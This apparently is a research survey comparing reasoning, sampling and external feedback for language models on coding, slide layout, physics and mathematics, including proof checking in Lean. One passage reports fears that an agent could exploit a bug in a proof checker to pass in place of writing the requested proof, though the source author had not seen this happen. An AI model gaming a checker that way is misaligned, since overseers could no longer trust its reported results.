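Li and Shi gave Claude Sonnet 4 fifteen hard coding tasks, such as comparing version numbers, and tried four strategies. In the first, the model reasoned at length before writing its program. In the second, it wrote many programs and an oracle chose among them. In the third, a single agent wrote its code, ran it and revised it using test reports. In the fourth, the model played both a writer and a reviewer, and the reviewer turned each test report into a list of defects for the writer to fix.

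| Token limit per task | Reasoning alone | Best-of-N with an oracle | Single agent with tests | Writer and reviewer with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 80.0% | 57.8% | 62.2% |
| 5,000 | 73.3% | 77.8% | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| 20,000 | 73.3% | 86.7% | 97.8% | 100% |

Best-of-N was clearly ahead at 1,000 tokens, probably because a loop with so few tokens could do little after its first draft. At 5,000 tokens, both loops did better than best-of-N. At 20,000, the writer and reviewer solved all fifteen tasks in each of three runs, while oracle sampling solved thirteen.

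The margin over oracle sampling is therefore two tasks. Repeating the runs shows that the result is stable on these fifteen tasks, but not how far it extends to others. Li and Shi also tested the writer-reviewer loop on 32 new tasks, where the number solved rose from 29 to 32, and on eleven larger ones, such as writing a JSON parser, where it solved all of them. Both tests compared the loop with a single attempt, which is a much easier baseline to beat than oracle sampling.

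The token figures were limits that the methods did not necessarily reach. With a limit of 20,000 tokens, the writer and reviewer generated an average of only 1,029 per task because the loop stopped once the tests passed. The single agent averaged 1,431. Dividing the roles saved tokens, but the two loops solved almost the same number of tasks.

Two other models also improved with the writer-reviewer loop. GPT-5 rose from 80.0% to 100%. Qwen3-235B rose from 71.1% to 93.3% and missed one task in every run, so a model's ability to use feedback limits its gains even when the feedback is exact.

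### Does internal compute reach a ceiling?

Li and Shi interpret the table as evidence that reasoning and sampling improve performance only up to a limit, and that test feedback raises it further. The formal argument for such a limit does not apply when the prompt fully specifies the program, so their interpretation depends on the measurements.

Those measurements are limited for reasoning, because Li and Shi ran this strategy only once at each limit. In another run, they gave thinking a larger share of the token allowance, and the model solved 13 of the 15 tasks (86.7%) using 4,137 tokens per task. The writer and reviewer solved 14 with 2,643 tokens in the same comparison. This narrowed the gap between reasoning and test feedback from four tasks to one, so the 73.3% in the main table resulted at least partly from how they divided the tokens.

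The division matters just as much for the loop. Li and Shi tried nine ways of splitting 10,000 tokens between writing programs, running them and reviewing the results. The loop solved 14 tasks when at least half of the tokens went to writing, and one task when a tenth did. They therefore gave most of the loop's allowance to writing. A fair comparison would tune each strategy in the same way, since a bad split can reduce the number of tasks solved by far more than the differences in the table.

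Sampling had not clearly levelled off either, since its best score came at the largest limit, nine points above its score at 5,000 tokens. In the mathematics experiments of Brown and colleagues, the oracle's score was still rising between 100 and 10,000 attempts. Three budgets on fifteen tasks are too few to show where sampling's score would stop rising here. They do show that Sonnet 4 solved more of these tasks by reading test reports than by sampling new programs within the same limit.

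### Changing what the reviewer sees

A second experiment kept the tasks and the writer the same and changed only what the reviewer saw. The reviewer received the code alone, the code with a linter's output, or the code with the failing test's report. A linter is a program that looks for suspicious patterns in source code without running it.

| Reviewer's information | Tasks solved at first | After review | Average rounds |
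|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 10 | 13 | 2.07 |
| Code and linter output | 11 | 13 | 2.07 |
| Code and test report | 11 | 14 | 1.53 |

Self-critique and test feedback each raised the number of tasks passed by three. The condition with tests finished one task ahead, but it had also started one ahead. Li and Shi ran each condition only once, and they are cautious about the difference in pass rates.

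Token use differed much more, at 2,643 tokens per task with test feedback and about 7,100 in the other two conditions. The tests mainly saved computation, because a reviewer with a test report can go straight to the fault instead of tracing many possible inputs to find one that fails.

The linter added nothing, which Li and Shi attribute to instrument coverage, the range of faults that a tool's output can reveal. The bugs in these tasks appeared only when the programs ran. A linter's output would usually be the same whether or not the program put beta.11 before beta.2, so it carries no information about that mistake. A test suite that runs the program but never compares pre-release labels has the same gap.

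Instrument coverage indicates which tools cannot help with a given fault. It is a weaker guide to how much a suitable tool will add, because that depends on what the model would have found unaided. The reviewer with only the code still repaired three programs. Li and Shi also tested only one part of the prediction for linters, and have not yet shown that a type checker, for example, helps with the type errors it is built to find.

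None of the three reviewers succeeded on the task of wrapping text that contains Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. With a limit of 20,000 tokens, the writer-reviewer loop solved it in every run. The reviewer in the smaller experiment had also seen the failing test, so missing information about the failure cannot explain its worse result. The larger token limit is a more likely explanation.

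### When the tests choose which version to keep

The tests guided the revisions and scored the result, and they also determined which version of a program the system kept. Because it kept the version that scored best, a revision that broke a working program did not lower the final score.

This rule very probably also applied to the reviewer that saw only the code, since Li and Shi describe it as a feature of the whole system and make no exception for self-critique. If so, the 13 solved tasks are an oracle result. The break rate was effectively zero, as it was when Huang and colleagues used an oracle to stop revision at a right answer. A programmer without those tests would have to rely on the model to choose which version to submit and could end up with fewer working programs.

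The 13 solved tasks are still evidence against a strict ceiling, because the model wrote every program that the oracle kept. In the code-only condition, the reviewer found enough faults for the writer to produce three more passing programs without a test report entering the context. The weights and the prompt evidently contained what the model needed for those tasks. The run with more thinking also solved 13 tasks, without any review.

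### Measuring a page or looking at it

An external tool should have a larger advantage in page layout than in code. A model writes the code for a slide without access to the rendered slide, and the exact position of a line of text depends on the fonts and the rendering software. The model could in principle calculate that position, but in practice it has to estimate it.

Li and Shi had a browser draw each page and report the position and size of every element. A program then counted faults such as overlapping text, content outside the frame and misaligned boxes. On 15 dense academic figures, a model that viewed screenshots passed 14, but the program found only 3 without faults.

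They attribute this mainly to the screenshots, because a fixed-size screenshot cuts off content that runs past the edge, and small overlaps are hard to see. But one of the figures that passed had two section titles printed on top of each other, well inside the frame, so the model either missed the visible overlap or ignored it. The model was also working through a checklist of required content, and some of the 14 figures may have passed because the checklist didn't cover layout.

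Giving the exact measurements back to Sonnet 4 reduced the number of faults in all four kinds of work:

| Work | Faults in a single version | Faults after revision | Reduction | Runs better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic figures | 0.57 | 0.15 | 74% | 17 / 2 |
| Slides | 1.25 | 0.33 | 73% | 13 / 1 |
| Web pages | 16.1 | 8.5 | 47% | 33 / 2 |
| Animations | 16.9 | 10.2 | 40% | 34 / 7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro started from worse slides and removed 93% of their faults with the same feedback. An exact list of faults does not guarantee a repair, since the web pages still had an average of 8.5 faults each after up to three rounds.

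Here too, Li and Shi used the same instrument to guide the revisions, choose the best version and score it. They acknowledge the circularity but argue that the thresholds are high enough for a counted fault to be visible. For example, text had to overlap by at least six pixels. Because a page without overlaps can still be ugly, it also matters whether people prefer the revised pages in proportion to the faults removed, which they have not yet tested.

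Their main defence is a comparison with another reviewer, a model that looked at screenshots and suggested changes. With this reviewer, the measured faults increased on slides and tended to increase on figures, so revision alone does not lower the number of faults.

However, this comparison changed more than the reviewer's information. The screenshot condition got worse, which could hardly have happened if the system had kept the version with the fewest measured faults, so the selection rule cannot have worked the same way there. Li and Shi describe the comparison as one review each, but the reductions they give for measured feedback are identical to those in the table, which allowed up to three rounds. Measured feedback probably had both better selection and more revision. The difference in selection between conditions also leaves a little doubt about the coding experiment.

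### Screenshots and measurements in other systems

A screenshot can be enough to reveal some faults. In an example from *Seeing is Improving* (2026), a model designed a Christmas card with a title so large that it ran into the silhouette of a castle. After viewing the rendered card, the model saw the overlap and fixed it. The overlap was large and inside the frame, unlike the cropped content and small collisions in many of the academic figures.

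Measurements can also miss faults if a program takes them at the wrong stage. *EditPPT* (2026) describes checks that compare the objects in a slide file before and after an edit. These checks cannot detect text that overflows its box or one shape hiding another when the slide is displayed, so a separate model inspects the rendered image. That image does not show whether the file's paragraphs are structured correctly. A numerical report therefore does not always reveal more faults than an image.

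Newer systems combine the two. In *ReDeck* (Tian, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the agent changes one thing on a slide and immediately receives the positions of the main elements and the change in the number of layout faults. If moving an image pushes a caption off the slide, the agent learns which edit caused it. *ReDeck* leaves screenshots out of this step because they often made the agent hallucinate. A separate critic looks at the rendered slides once per round to judge the design and the flow of the presentation. With equal limits on model calls, *ReDeck* outperformed earlier slide generators with GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1.

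In *EcoVid*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure overlap throughout a narrated animation by dividing the area that two elements share by the area of the smaller one. They found that vision models could not locate elements precisely on crowded frames, so the shifts the models proposed often left the overlap in place. EcoVid repairs the layout from measurements and uses images only for one overall revision at the end. It reduced layout defects to 2.8% and cut token use by 84%. It also changed how the agent handles speech timing and its own history, so those savings did not all come from replacing screenshots.

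### Tasks with few mistakes left to correct

On a set of factual research tasks, Sonnet 4 scored 0.98 before any feedback, so search results could improve almost nothing. Li and Shi explain that the facts were well documented and the model already knew them. The tasks therefore provide little evidence about obscure or recent facts, on which models without search do much worse. Scores on their video-editing tasks also started high, and review produced no significant gain.

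### Feedback or just another attempt?

A model that repairs a program after reading a test report also gets another attempt at writing it, so either could explain an improvement. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the two effects with a placebo. Three Qwen2.5-Coder models attempted 378 short Python tasks and could retry up to eight times. Before a retry, the model saw the original task alone, its failed program with only a notice that it was wrong, or its failed program with the actual test output. In a fourth condition, it also had to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting the program.

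| Model size | Original task only | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output | Test output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Starting over worked best for the two smaller models and about as well as the best alternative for the largest, and it used the fewest tokens at every size. Providing the test output was never significantly better than giving the bare notice, even though the output came from the same tests that determined the score. Compared with a single attempt, the smallest model appeared to gain 12.2 points from test feedback, but it gained more from starting over.

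Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. Models that were shown their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh. Gu and colleagues saw the same tendency in reasoning models that read their earlier answers. Showing the models correct solutions to other tasks did no measurable harm, so the longer prompt did not cause the loss. Across six configurations from two model families, seeing a failed program did less harm when first attempts were more successful. The harm was 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of tasks at first and 1.9 points for one that solved 71%.

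In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026), test output gave no advantage over fresh sampling on tasks where ordinary sampling had already failed. The study used 290 cases in which none of eight programs by a very small model had passed the public tests. Each method then had four more tries, and a success had to pass hidden tests as well. Showing the failed code alone solved 8 cases, and adding generic advice raised this to 11. Adding facts from the test run solved 26, the same number as fresh sampling, so the facts only made up for the harm of showing the failed code. Their benefit over generic advice reversed in a small additional sample.

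These models are all small, and the trend in Verma's data suggests that stronger ones should lose less from seeing their failures. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, found something close to this on HumanEval's 164 problems. Each model could make five attempts, either revising after an error message or starting over.

| Model | Repair | Five fresh attempts | Tokens, repair | Tokens, fresh |
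|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

The smallest model again did better with fresh attempts, while two of the larger ones solved four and six more problems with repair. The comparison is imperfect because the fresh attempts used more random sampling than the repairs.

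Repair's apparent saving in tokens is less certain. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the fresh condition sampled five programs for every problem. A user who has the tests could also stop sampling at the first success. For Llama 3.3 70B, one round of fresh programs used about 46,000 tokens, and the model solved roughly five problems in six at the first attempt. Stopping early would have reduced the fresh condition's total to around 80,000 tokens, less than repair used. That would agree with Verma, who let both methods stop early and found that fresh attempts used fewer tokens.

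Repair rates also depended on the kind of error. Arimbur's models repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name but only 45% of those that ran and returned a wrong answer. The error message includes the undefined name, but after a wrong answer the model has to find the faulty logic itself. In a small test on 50 competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 0% to 16% with repair. Its first programs failed partly because of the required input and output format, which an error message can clarify without helping with the algorithm.

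### Software repair without running the code

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 7,745 public records of agents fixing bugs in real projects and counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task. They then gave three agents 200 bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems reported in open-source projects, and either allowed or prohibited running the project's code. The official tests were hidden in both conditions.

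| Agent and model | Fixed without running code | Fixed with unrestricted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 127 of 200 | 131 of 200 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 147 of 200 | 148 of 200 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 20 of 200 | 20 of 200 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Claude Code used 56–62% fewer tokens when it could not run code. The ban relied on the prompt and on missing software, and Claude Code still got a usable test result in some cases. When Lin and colleagues blocked test commands outright on 100 of the bugs, Claude Code fixed 63, compared with 67 when unrestricted. The samples were too small to rule out a benefit of about five points from running code for most agents. The models may also have seen some of the projects' later fixes in training, although only a minority of their patches were identical to those fixes.

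This is a harder test of feedback than Li and Shi's because the agents had to choose or write their own tests. All the agents could still search and read the project's files, so the study does not compare feedback with internal compute alone. Reading the code was apparently enough to find the right place to change, since Claude Code and Codex edited at least one correct file in over 95% of cases without running anything. They completed 54–66% of cases with a single edit.

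OpenCode, the weakest agent, fixed 31 bugs when it was allowed one test run, but 20 when it was allowed any number. With unlimited runs, long test reports filled its context, and it more often finished without producing a patch.

For the two commercial agents, the main problem was instrument coverage, meaning which faults their checks could detect. Of the patches that failed to fix a bug, 81–100% had passed the agents' own checks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review, notes that the tests a model writes tend to share the mistakes of the code it writes alongside them. If a model's code wrongly sorts beta.11 before beta.2, the model may also write a test that expects this order, and the faulty program will pass.

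## Mathematics and theoretical physics: answers that follow from the question

In mathematics and much of theoretical physics, the question determines the answer, so a model that fails to find it is not missing a fact about the world. These fields are therefore the strongest test of what internal compute can do.

The physicist and science writer von Hippel (2026) set a test of this kind, described in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*. The task was to compute the ninth in a series of increasingly fine corrections to a formula for how particles scatter. Researchers knew in principle how to do it, but the computation seemed out of reach. Claude completed it about a month after the challenge.

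In most of the well-known results of 2026, however, the models also had tools. Programs, literature searches and proof checkers can do work the model would otherwise have to do itself, though they don't measure anything in the world.

Conditions varied widely across three results from autumn 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof about the equations of fluid flow. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a faster algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 50 physics calculations, and the table shows their best agent, GPT-6 Astra.

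| Result | Output tokens | Could run code | Could read the literature | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 130 billion | Yes | Yes, in a stored copy of the internet | Lean, a proof checker |
| 3-SAT | 14 million | Not listed | Not listed | Lean |
| Physics, with search | 18,000 per problem | Yes | Yes | Experts' numerical answers |
| Physics, without search | 20,000 per problem | Yes | No | Experts' numerical answers |

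### Physics calculations with and without the literature

Chandra and colleagues collected unpublished problems that would typically take a world expert about a day or less. One problem is to redo a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions for four dimensions. The solver has to know or find the paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically. One of the paper's authors needed about a day.

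Five agents attempted all the problems twice, once with web search and once without:

| Agent | Solved with search | Solved without search | Output tokens per problem, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | 18,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | 143,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | 115,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | 460,000 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | 194,000 |

In total, the agents solved 177 of 250 with search and 174 without. Each agent ran only once per condition, so chance could explain a difference of this size. Many problems need detailed formulas from papers not included in the prompt, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized large parts of the literature. The models could also have derived some formulas themselves. Either way, internal compute replaced search far better here than on obscure facts about people and films.

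Search also caused some mistakes. Opus copied starting values from a relevant paper although the prompt specified different ones, and it solved the same problem correctly without search. On the four-dimensional problem, Gemini and GLM used the paper's formulas without adapting them from five dimensions. Without search, they made a different mistake, calculating lengths where the problem required areas.

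DeepSeek generated 25 times as many tokens per problem as Astra but solved about half as many problems, so the extra tokens did not make up for a weaker model. Because this comparison is between models, we cannot tell from it whether DeepSeek would have done worse with fewer tokens.

One problem, which no agent solved, gave a curve and asked for a differential equation that produces it. The person who set the problem had started from the equation, so they had information the agents lacked, and the solution also depended on a loose reading of the prompt. Two other prompts left a convention open, and the graders accepted more than one answer. A physics question determines its answer only if it is complete, and these three problems were at least partly limited by missing information.

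At first, Astra seemed to have made several more errors. When the experts rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle mistakes, and their corrected answers matched Astra's. They rechecked only when the answers disagreed, so they would have missed a mistake that Astra and an expert had both made.

Every agent could run programs, so the test does not measure reasoning alone. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to doing so, with 43 problems that change the assumptions behind a published result and require the solver to work out what follows. Without tools, five models each solved between 8 and 32 of them. With tools, four of the five completed more, but they still made conceptual errors and left out parts of the argument, as one would expect if the tools helped mainly with computation.

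Chandra and colleagues wrote in October that autonomous agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in physics. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the theory of black holes (Anthropic, *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes*, 2026).

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once, exchanged 2.7 million messages, and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put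 the cost in the "millions of dollars".

The agents had help from OpenAI staff, who gave different groups different versions of the problem, so that some tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others that they can blow up. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them this solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to summarize the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on, including to the group that succeeded. They also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model during the run, so the weights changed.

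These summaries came from the agents' own work, so they added little outside information. The staff mainly helped with selection, by deciding which problem looked promising and having the groups share their best ideas. On smaller problems, internal methods have often failed at choosing among a model's own attempts.

Some outside information may have reached the system in other ways. OpenAI started the project after hearing a rumour that two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. The rumour turned out to concern Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had solved a related problem. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before its release. It thinks de-identified data from the pair's use of OpenAI products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it cannot rule this out.

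The run combined sampling and reflection: many agents tried different approaches in parallel, and they read and built on earlier results. OpenAI did not report a control in which independent agents used the same number of tokens, so the proof doesn't show which of the two mattered more. It also doesn't show that the problem needed 130 billion tokens. The system used about 300 billion tokens across everything it attempted, and OpenAI announced the problems it solved. As with pass@k, a success chosen from many attempts is weak evidence of how often a comparable attempt would succeed.

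### An algorithm that no test run can check

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches, and the task is to find out whether some setting of the switches meets them all. With n switches, there are 2ⁿ settings to try. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that every algorithm for the problem needs time that grows exponentially with n. Many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on this hypothesis.

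An internal Claude model refuted the hypothesis on October 16, 2026, with no human input. Its algorithm takes at most

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where O allows for a constant factor. The exponent grows more slowly than n, which the hypothesis had ruled out. The model used about one nine-thousandth as many tokens as the Navier–Stokes run, or roughly as many as a single agent in that run used on average. OpenAI's model found an algorithm with the same bound on the same day.

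Anthropic did not list the model's tools in its statement on how the result came about, so it is unclear whether the search used only internal compute. Running the new algorithm would have been of little use anyway. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm uses the old method of trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables or clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Any feasible test would run only the old method and could not reveal a fault in the new part, so only a proof can show that the algorithm works.

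### What a proof checker returns

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A Lean user writes the theorem and every step of the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel then accepts or rejects the proof. Lean can also list the axioms that the proof relies on, which would reveal whether the user had assumed the result.

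Spelling out every step of a proof takes a lot of text. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote a complete formal version in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

The text of a proof determines whether the proof is valid, so a checker's verdict adds no Shannon information. The verdict is still usable information for a language model, which often misjudges its own arguments. It also lets a system generate many attempts at a formal proof and return one that passes the check.

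Lean also identifies the first step in a proof that does not follow from the ones before it. The exponential saving that Wolf and colleagues proved for reflection depends on locating the first wrong step, which is difficult for models. But Lean accepts valid steps that do not help complete the proof, so the model has to recognize those itself.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 that is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much a checker can settle. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, that consists of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. They had established four things:

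| Question | How they answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does it prove that statement and not a similar one? | Two independent programs compared the two |
| Is every step valid? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

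Finding a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took more than 160 years, but one of these checkers verified it in under 28 minutes, according to the log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people feared an agent might exploit one instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unprompted. One of the checkers used on the Riemann proof was Breitner's own, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

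Lean cannot answer the first question in the table, because it checks the theorem in the file and not what the author meant to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI has also retracted three papers because of a sign error. Those papers had no Lean code, and a formal proof would have exposed this kind of mistake.

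The two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis show a milder form of the same limit. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Lean theorem has (log log n)² in the exponent where its paper has log log n. The Lean bound is slightly weaker but still refutes the hypothesis. At Anthropic, AI models compared the formal proof with the printed one. The process therefore still relied partly on self-verification, although formal checking had reduced the task from judging a long argument to reading a short statement.

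### Grading proofs without a checker

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which set six problems requiring full proofs, allows a rough comparison of sampling, self-verification and formal checking. *Data Story · AI × Formal Verification* reports that Harmonic's system Aristotle, which wrote its proofs in Lean, solved five.

Yichen Huang and Lin Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, also solved five, without a proof checker. Their system has a model write a solution, asks the same model to act as a strict grader and list the errors, and has it revise. It accepts a solution only after several successful checks in a row. The system solved five problems with each of three models. When the same models had instead written 32 solutions per problem and chosen the best, they had earned far fewer points:

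| Model | 32 attempts, one chosen | Verification and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% of points | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% of points | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% of points | 5 of 6 problems |

Reflection worked much better here than it did for the small models on school and competition mathematics, perhaps partly because a written proof gives a grader more to examine than a final number does. But the two methods did not have equal budgets, and the system could keep revising until a solution passed or it gave up, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. The experiment shows that self-verification can sometimes replace a proof checker on problems of this difficulty, but not that revising is a better use of tokens than sampling.

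Training can improve a model's judgement of its own proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier on proofs that human experts had scored. They then trained a model to write proofs, rewarding it both for proofs that the verifier rated highly and for grading its own work accurately. Without such training, a model that wrote and graded a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when the verifier could easily find a flaw.

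The trained model also solved five of the six Olympiad problems. On the 2024 Putnam, a university competition, it scored 118 out of 120 when it could generate, grade and refine many proofs, while the best human contestant scored 90. It used no proof checker when it answered. It had learned the experts' standards from their judgements during training, so it could apply those standards later using only internal compute. This agrees with what Ding and colleagues found with images.

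A model working on an open research problem can also be too sceptical of a correct result. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude improved the known lower bound on the share of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis. The full proof superseded this result in November. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a run of 31 million output tokens. After about 650 failed ideas, some 60 copies of the model ran programs, checked formulas numerically and reviewed one another's arguments.

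Claude at first doubted its finding, and Anthropic suggests this was because it had learned from its training data how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. It reached the result after some encouraging prompts from staff. The encouragement contained no mathematics, so the model already had what it needed to continue. The same prompts could also have encouraged a model that was wrong, so the numerical checks and a formal proof were better grounds for accepting the result than the model's confidence.

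## Agents that can check or predict an outcome

An agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action, reads the result and chooses what to do next. At each step it can reason further, call a tool, or predict what the tool would return and continue as if the prediction were true. For example, an agent that has just edited the version-number function could reread its code, run the tests, or predict that they will pass.

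Reasoning uses tokens. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *The Danger of Overthinking* paying $1,400 to run OpenAI's o1 on a set of software bugs at high reasoning effort and $400 at low effort. A tool call also uses tokens, because the agent has to read the output, and it may need preparation. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Interpretation* that testing one patch, or proposed change to a program, can require downloading the project, building it and starting an isolated environment. Training a coding model can require about 100,000 such tests. Some actions, such as sending a payment, cannot be undone. Predicting the outcome usually takes the fewest resources, but if the prediction is wrong, the agent builds on a mistake.

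A simple rule compares these costs. Let p be the chance that the prediction is right, L the cost of building on a wrong one, and C the cost of checking. If the check is reliable, it is worth making when

(1 − p) × L > C

Suppose a wrong prediction about a test would waste 10,000 tokens, and running the test uses 300. If the agent's predictions are right 95% of the time, skipping the test wastes 500 tokens on average, so the agent should run it. At 98%, skipping wastes only 200, so the agent should skip it. The decision therefore depends on how accurate the model's predictions are, and on whether it can identify the ones that are likely to be wrong.

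### Predicting what a program will return

A program and its input usually determine the output, so predicting the output is a compute-limited task. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained Code World Model (CWM), a model with 32 billion parameters, partly on records of programs running. The records covered more than 120 million Python functions and listed the value of every local variable after each line. The team then tested CWM on CruxEval, a set of 800 short Python functions with inputs.

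| How CWM predicted the output | Correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 66.6% | – |
| By writing out the variables line by line | 87.7% | 497 |
| By reasoning in ordinary language | 94.3% | 1,164 |

Reasoning removed more than four fifths of the errors without any new information. A Python interpreter would have returned the exact answer almost immediately, so prediction makes sense here only if the agent has no interpreter or cannot easily set up what the program needs.

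Better prediction did not make the model better at fixing bugs. In a smaller experiment with 8-billion-parameter models, adding the execution records to the training data raised accuracy on CruxEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. The share of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%. Adding three million records of agents working on software projects raised the share of bugs fixed to 22.1%. Those records showed agents choosing commands and reading the responses, which is closer to what fixing bugs requires.

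Reasoning can show that a program will never stop, which an observer cannot learn by running it, because a program still running after an hour might stop later. *CWM* describes a set of 230 small programs, half of which stop on every input. The model classified 94% of them correctly with reasoning, compared with 37% when it answered directly. But *CWM* notes that in real software, hundreds or thousands of loops stop for every one that does not. At a ratio of a thousand to one, a model that wrongly flagged 6% of the loops that stop would raise about 60 false alarms for each real fault. Running the flagged programs for a few seconds would expose many of these false alarms.

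### How small errors accumulate

An agent that predicts instead of checking often bases each prediction on the last one, so one mistake can make the later ones wrong. If each prediction has a 95% chance of being right when the earlier ones are right, the chance that ten in a row are all right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Accuracy per step | All right after 5 steps | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
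| 95% | 77% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |

To get through ten steps with 95% confidence, the agent would need to be right about 99.5% of the time at each one.

This calculation assumes that every step is equally hard and that the model never repairs a mistake. In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) measured CWM's performance in practice by having it predict the result of one to five text operations in a row, such as reversing the case of letters or cutting off an ending.

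| Operations in a row | Expected if errors were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 91% | 75% |
| 3 | 87% | 58% |
| 4 | 82% | 39% |
| 5 | 79% | 25% |

Errors accumulated much faster than the simple formula predicts. Part of the gap could come from how Rahmani chose the operations. Each had only ten trials, and Rahmani kept those with at least nine right answers, so some probably qualified by luck. But even 90% accuracy per operation would give 59% after five operations, more than twice the measured figure.

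Rahmani attributes these errors to the model reading tokens instead of letters. The same characters can form different tokens depending on the surrounding text, so each operation may leave text that is harder for the model to process than ordinary words. The model made no mistakes on 70 programs that combined five operations on other kinds of data, such as numbers and lists. An agent could therefore safely predict the results of some operations and check the rest, if it knew which were which.

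A second experiment isolated a different error. The model had to track several variables while a program repeatedly swapped their values, for up to 128 steps. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. When it failed, it had usually miscopied the next line of the program from the prompt, then correctly worked out the effect of the wrong line. When Rahmani supplied the right line at every step, the model was still 90% accurate after 128 steps, or about 99.9% per step.

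Checking the real values periodically would limit this damage. An agent that checked every ten steps would restart from correct values each time, so an error could affect at most ten steps before the agent had a chance to find it.

### Judging patches without running them

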